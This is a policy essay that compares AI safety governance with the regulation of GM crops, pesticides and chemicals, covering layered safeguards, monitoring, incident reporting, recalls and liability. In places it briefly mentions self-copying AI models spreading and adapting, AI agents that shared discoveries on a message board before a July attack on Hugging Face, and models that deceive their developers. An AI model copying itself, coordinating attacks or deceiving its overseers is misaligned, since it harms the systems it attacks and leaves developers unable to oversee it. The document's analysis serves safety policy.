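AI safeguards can be layered, much as two toxins can be used together against insects. If one insect in a million can survive each toxin, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one in a trillion can survive both. The same calculation works for AI safeguards only if one trick can't defeat both layers. Two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same attack, whereas a filter and a physical limit on outgoing data are less likely to fail together.

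### Where biology misleads

Media reports often reduce this argument to a comparison with invasive species, as in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. The comparison is useful for thinking about how self-copying AI could become established, but software differs from organisms in ways that affect both the danger and the remedy.

Cells make mistakes when they copy DNA, and these mutations supply much of the variation on which evolution works. A self-copying AI model would hardly change in this way, because computers can copy a file perfectly and check the result. Every copy would therefore share the same weaknesses, and defenders who had learned to recognise one copy could look for the others.

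Copies could still change in other ways. An AI agent can save what it learns in a file and give the file to its copies, whereas a toad that learns to avoid a trap doesn't pass the lesson to its tadpoles. Agents can also share discoveries without reproducing, as OpenAI's did on their message board before the July attack. Agents could then adapt in minutes, while insects need several generations to become resistant to a toxin.

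A person or another AI system could also redesign the software on purpose. Mutations appear by chance, so insects that need two of them to survive a pair of toxins usually take a long time to become resistant, whereas a programmer can write both changes in one afternoon. Rates of resistance in nature are therefore a poor guide to how quickly malicious software could improve, though defenders can redesign their software just as deliberately.

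The greatest advantage for defenders is that every copy of a model runs on a machine that somebody powers and usually pays for, whereas bentgrass seeds can grow in a ditch that nobody inspects. Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who rents AI chips in quantity and investigate sudden changes in use. Models had difficulty with identity checks in RepliBench, which suggests that these measures would help. They would do less about hacked machines, or about models small enough to run on a home computer.

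Software companies can also respond faster than weed inspectors, because they can send a repair to every affected machine in the world within hours. But the owners still have to install it. Microsoft released a fix for the main flaw used by the Conficker worm in October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared, and Conficker still infected millions of computers.

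## After release: monitoring, producer stewardship and recall

Somebody has to notice that a product is causing harm before anyone can repair or withdraw it. GMO and chemical laws assign much of this monitoring to the producer, which knows the product best but has little incentive to find harm.

### Looking for expected and unexpected harm

Post-market monitoring is the systematic observation of a product's effects after its release or sale. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2001 directive on GMO releases, producers must use it to check whether the assumptions in the risk assessment were correct and to look for harmful effects that nobody anticipated.

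Case-specific monitoring serves the first aim and is required only if a crop's risk assessment identified something to look for. If assessors expect insects to become resistant to a Bt crop, for example, the company collects insects from the fields and tests them. General surveillance serves the second aim and is compulsory for every GMO on sale. According to the European Commission's *About monitoring plans and reports*, the monitoring plan becomes part of the consent, so a company that ignores it breaks the terms on which it may sell the GMO.

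General surveillance is hard to do well. MON 810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto, has for most of the past two decades been the only GM crop that EU farmers grew commercially. Monsanto relied largely on a questionnaire that about 250 farmers answered each year. The European Food Safety Authority found no sign of harm in the results but repeatedly criticised the method. If one farmer in a thousand could see a particular effect, the chance that a survey of 250 would include such a farmer is

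1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%.

Farmers are also unlikely to notice what happens beyond their own fields. In its standard form for monitoring reports, the European Commission therefore also asks companies about wider surveillance networks and published research.

The ten-year limit on consent should make an authority review monitoring results before renewing it, but consent can continue past the limit while a renewal is pending. The EU approved MON 810 maize for growing in 1998, and Monsanto applied for renewal in 2007. More than fifteen years later the EU still hadn't decided, and farmers could keep planting the maize in the meantime. The Council of the European Union (2002) advised that monitoring could last for a different period than the consent, which makes sense for harms that appear slowly.

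Each GMO also has a nine-character unique identifier, such as MON-00810-6 for MON 810. Companies must pass the code on when they sell goods containing the GMO and keep records of the sale for five years, so inspectors can trace a shipment to its suppliers and buyers. The developer must also supply a laboratory method for detecting the GMO, which lets inspectors test whether the grain matches the paperwork.

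### What AI developers have to report

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that learns its chemical may pose a substantial risk has to tell the EPA, generally within 30 days, even if no accident has happened. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, without admitting liability, after the EPA accused it of withholding information about PFOA, including evidence that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus.

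AI law in late 2026 mostly asks for reports of incidents.

| Law | Position in late 2026 | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
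| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as hiring tools | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest harms |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. California's definition mostly covers events that kill or injure people, but it also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it is debatable whether California's law required a report. The EU's code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and suggests reporting them within five days. These deadlines run from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report an incident long after it happens without breaking the law. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until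 a week after the attack's peak.

A duty like TSCA's would fill part of this gap. A developer that found a reliable way around its safeguards, or a dangerous ability its earlier tests had missed, would have to tell a regulator before anyone used it.

Providers of hosted models can look for harm in their own records. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September and closed the accounts. It could not have seen the same attack if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines. The EU's code of practice expects its signatories to monitor their models after release, but for open-weight models they have to rely mainly on outside researchers, public reports and users who volunteer information. Monitoring hosted models also intrudes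 on users' privacy, because a person or another AI system has to examine private conversations.

Tracing an AI model's origin is harder than tracing genetically modified maize. The AI Now Institute identifies the uncertain provenance of AI components as an obstacle to both monitoring and recall. A hash can identify one exact set of weights, but it changes completely if a user alters a single weight. The code for MON 810 maize still applies when breeders cross the inserted gene into new varieties. An equivalent for AI would have to identify models derived from the original. Hugging Face lets people name the model they started from, but the accuracy of that record depends on their honesty. Researchers can sometimes recognise a modified copy by comparing its weights with those of the suspected parent, much as inspectors test grain for a known gene. This method fails for a distilled model, which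 shares none of its parent's weights.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, but it exempts many open-source models. It doesn't require an identifier that stays with a model through each modification.

### Responsible Care

Product stewardship is the producer's responsibility for a product's safety throughout its life, including its use by customers. The chemical industry's main programme for this is Responsible Care, which began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

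The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched its version in 1989. Five years earlier, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People living far from a plant tended not to distinguish good companies from bad ones. Nash writes that trade associations impose environmental codes mainly where the public thinks an industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe.

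The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, and the one on product stewardship asked companies to check how their suppliers and customers handled chemicals. The codes specified activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions but set no amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

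King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used data from the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

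Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for the reputation and then did little. But the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore urge caution about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it didn't speed it up.

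The programme may still have had benefits that this comparison does not measure. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and Responsible Care may have put pressure on non-members by drawing attention to them. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier at the start.

Later research supports the finding on pollution but gives a better result for accidents. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, and in a separate paper that it reduced accidents by about 69%. Both results could be right, because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while neighbours bear much of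 the harm from routine emissions. If the same is true of AI, voluntary programmes should do better at preventing the theft of a company's model weights than at preventing fraud against strangers.

The association eventually tightened the programme by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes generally have impartial checks and a credible threat of action by government or campaigners.

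### Making the instructions binding

Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set more detailed expectations for pesticide makers in the International Code of Conduct on Pesticide Management. The code covers a pesticide from manufacture to the disposal of empty containers. It says that small farmers and workers in hot climates should avoid pesticides that need protective clothing which is uncomfortable, expensive or hard to obtain. This provision addresses the common excuse that a product is safe if people wear the right equipment. The code also asks companies to stop selling and recall a product if no instructions can make its risk acceptable. It is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether governments write it into law.

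The United States made part of stewardship compulsory by giving pesticide labels legal force. Under FIFRA, the EPA approves the directions on each label, and anyone who uses the product against those directions breaks federal law. A farmer who sprays closer to a stream than the label allows can face a penalty even if the spraying does no harm. Only trained and certified people, or workers they supervise, may apply the most hazardous products.

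A binding label still has to be practical to follow. In 2017 the weedkiller dicamba drifted from fields of engineered crops and damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans. The EPA added restrictions, including limits on the hours and wind speeds at which farmers could spray. In 2020 a federal appeals court struck down the approvals for this use, partly because the agency had ignored evidence that many users would not follow the label.

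AI developers also publish rules for users, but these are mostly contract terms. A provider can close the account of someone who breaks them. The publisher of an open-weight model can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but to enforce it, the publisher has to find the offender and sue. The EU AI Act comes closer to the pesticide label, because it will require organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, though this duty has been postponed to December 2027 or later.

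A wider rule could make it an offence to offer the public a model from which someone has deliberately removed safeguards against mass harm. Police would seldom discover someone using such a model at home, but they could find the websites that distribute it, just as inspectors can find a shop that sells restricted pesticides to anyone who asks. The rule would need an exception for safety researchers, who remove safeguards to study them.

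### What AI companies have promised

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care more than pesticide law. Each company decides which dangerous abilities to test for, what protections to add and when to revise the document. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and rewrote its whole framework around roadmaps of planned safety work and regular risk reports. Publishing more information helps outsiders judge the company, but they have fewer fixed commitments to hold it to.

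On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court.

The external auditor is an improvement on the early Responsible Care, in which companies assessed their own compliance. The small number of signatories may also help. King and Lenox compare the chemical programme with a more successful one in the American nuclear industry, where a few operators inspected one another after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But those operators faced little competition, and a federal regulator could shut down a reactor if their own scheme failed. AI companies compete fiercely, and the accord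 gives no one a comparable power.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Enforcement gives the public some protection against empty promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A law that set minimum contents for every framework and let a regulator reject inadequate ones would reduce that incentive.

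Better data would be at least as useful as tougher penalties. King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims only because the law required thousands of factories to report their emissions in the same format, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no such reporting system, but if regulators collected comparable figures from every large developer on incidents, blocked misuse and known ways around safeguards, researchers could find out in a few years whether companies that signed the accord did better than the rest.

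### StarLink: seven years to clear a trace

StarLink was a maize engineered to make Cry9C, a protein that kills certain insects. Cry9C breaks down slowly in conditions like those of the human stomach, as do many proteins that cause food allergies. The EPA couldn't tell whether people would react to it. In 1998 the agency let the company that became Aventis sell StarLink for animal feed and industrial use only, and made the company responsible for keeping it out of human food.

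The restriction depended on farmers, grain stores and lorry drivers keeping Cry9C maize separate from other yellow maize that looked the same. EPA's *Draft White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein* (2007) reports that farmers planted 9,018 acres of it in 1998, 247,694 in 1999 and 350,420 in 2000, never more than 0.43% of American maize. Some growers later said that nobody had told them about the restriction.

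In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells made by Kraft. Kraft recalled the shells, and a second recall, of shells from Safeway stores, followed on 11 October (Harl, Ginder and colleagues, *The StarLink Situation*). Aventis stopped selling the seed on 26 September and asked the EPA to cancel its registration on 12 October. Companies eventually recalled more than 300 products.

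By then StarLink had mixed with far more maize than its growers had harvested. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported an Aventis estimate that 430 million bushels, mostly from the 1999 crop, contained some StarLink. That is 4% to 5% of a year's American harvest, about ten times StarLink's share of the maize acreage. Japan, the largest foreign buyer, almost stopped buying for a time. A farmer named Yoder told CBS News' *The Starlink Nightmare* that he had lost $10,000 to $15,000 even though he had planted no StarLink.

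Aventis paid growers a premium of 25 cents a bushel to send StarLink to feed mills and ethanol plants. It also supplied test strips that could detect one StarLink kernel among 800. More than 400 mills and grain stores ran over four million tests. The share of positive results fell from about 9.5% in 2001 to 0.01% in the year to September 2006, which amounts to halving roughly every six months. In April 2008, more than seven years after the first recall, the FDA followed the EPA's recommendation and withdrew its advice to test for StarLink.

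It remains unclear whether Cry9C can cause allergies. The EPA's scientific advisers thought there was a medium likelihood that it was a potential allergen, but a low probability that people would react to the small amounts in food. Officials investigated consumers' complaints but never established a link to the protein. The Pew Charitable Trusts note that everyone involved still agreed that StarLink needed to be controlled, partly to preserve confidence in American grain. Farmers won a $110 million settlement in 2003. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated in 2007 that the episode had lowered American maize prices by about 7% for at least a year.

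The EPA never again approved a crop only for animal feed. Restricting the maize to feed was reasonable in principle, but the people who handled it lacked the equipment to comply and had little reason to. A rule that lets anyone download a model but permits only some uses would have the same problem.

### LibertyLink: a trial that came back

When Bayer bought Aventis's crop business in 2002, it acquired LLRICE601, an experimental long-grain rice from the LibertyLink line, which tolerates a particular weedkiller. Field trials had ended in 2001, and the company had never sought permission to sell the rice.

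In 2006 traces of Bayer's genetically modified rice appeared in the commercial supply. Bayer informed the government at the end of July, and the USDA announced the discovery on 18 August. *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (Endres and Johnson, 2011) reports that rice futures fell by nearly 14% and that European shops removed American rice from their shelves. In their legal complaint, the farmers put their losses at about $150 million within four days. Russia, Mexico, Japan and the EU banned American rice or tightened their checks on it. *Bayer To Pay $750 Mln To Settle Genetic Rice Lawsuits*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, mentions an allegation that the strain had reached more than 30% of American rice land.

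That November the USDA approved LLRICE601 because it closely resembled rice the department had already cleared. Approval made the traces legal in the United States, but foreign customers could still refuse the rice. A second unapproved strain turned up in seed in early 2007. The USDA investigated for more than a year but could not determine how LLRICE601 had entered the commercial supply. The EU kept its special import checks until 2010, nine years after the trials had ended.

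Farmers had begun to sue within weeks, and they won all six jury trials counted in Claims Journal's *Bayer Pays $750 Million to Settle Rice Contamination Cases* (2011). In July 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to farmers who had grown long-grain rice between 2006 and 2010. It denied negligence (DW, *GM rice settlement*, 2011). Nobody had linked the rice to any illness (Nuss, *Bayer to pay $750M in genetic rice settlement*, 2011), and the whole cost came from losing customers who didn't want it.

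### Withdrawing a model

The provider of a hosted model can act much faster than Aventis or Bayer could. In March 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline about 16 hours after launch because users had taught it to post racist messages. The obstacles are more often commercial than technical. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A company withdrawing a model for safety reasons would face the same complaints, and perhaps others from hospitals or banks that had built services on it.

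Withdrawing open weights removes only the official copy. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the model WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the files put them back online.

The StarLink recall depended on conditions that open weights don't meet. People and animals ate the contaminated maize, so the stock shrank by itself. Most American farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, so seed companies could cut off the source. Nearly all the grain also passed through mills and stores that could test it. Websites that host models and companies that rent out computers could run similar checks and refuse any file that matched a recalled model, though they would catch careless users more often than determined ones.

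Faisal Hoque, a business writer, argues in Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* that testing a product, selling it and withdrawing it if necessary is the wrong approach for AI. He gives three reasons. Developing a drug costs $1.1 billion on average, so regulators have few companies to watch, whereas many people can build or adapt a capable model. Drugs need factories and transport, but anybody can copy software at almost no cost. And AI companies release new models within weeks, long before a drug-style review would finish.

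Only the second reason is about recall, and it is right about open weights. Hoque extends it to hosted models by citing Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Withdrawing Claude would not affect those models. But copying a model's abilities through its answers takes effort and usually gives an imperfect result, so withdrawal still reduces the danger. Hoque also makes recalls of physical goods sound easier than they are, since StarLink was a physical product and took seven years to clear. His practical advice is sounder. He tells companies to find the points where an AI error would be irreversible and prepare a fallback for each.

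Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's evaluation of the model raises a serious and substantiated concern. The AI Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

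For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can do all of this with a hosted model. With open weights, it can only stop distributing the files and ask known customers to stop using them. The Commission's power is therefore most useful before publication, when a provider that expects a fine may decide to wait.

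### Liability in place of recall

The law can make a producer pay for harm even when nobody can retrieve the product. Bayer could still compensate the rice farmers for their lost sales, and other seed companies learned what a careless field trial might cost. Liability also works without a regulator predicting the harm.

The rice farmers had advantages that victims of AI will often lack. A DNA test showed whose product had contaminated the crop, the market price made the loss measurable, and Bayer was rich enough to pay. Someone who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice may never learn which model produced it. Even if she does, the developer can argue that the scammer chose to misuse the model and could have used another just as well. The AI Now Institute regards proof of liability and causation as significant barriers in AI cases.

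Claims against the provider of a hosted product are more promising. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI to proceed. A 14-year-old boy had used the company's chatbot heavily before his suicide. The provider was known, and there were records of the conversations.

The EU has made such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. A court may presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It wouldn't have helped the rice farmers, whose losses were commercial. It also exempts free and open-source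 software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will probably have to decide whether this exemption covers model weights that a large company gives away to promote its other products.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm greater than it could pay for. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether its model causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. A government could likewise require insurance before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. The insurer would then have its own reason to examine the model while the developer could still change it. Insurers might refuse to cover a harmless model because they had no past claims from which to set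 a price, so the government would probably have to provide some of the cover at first.
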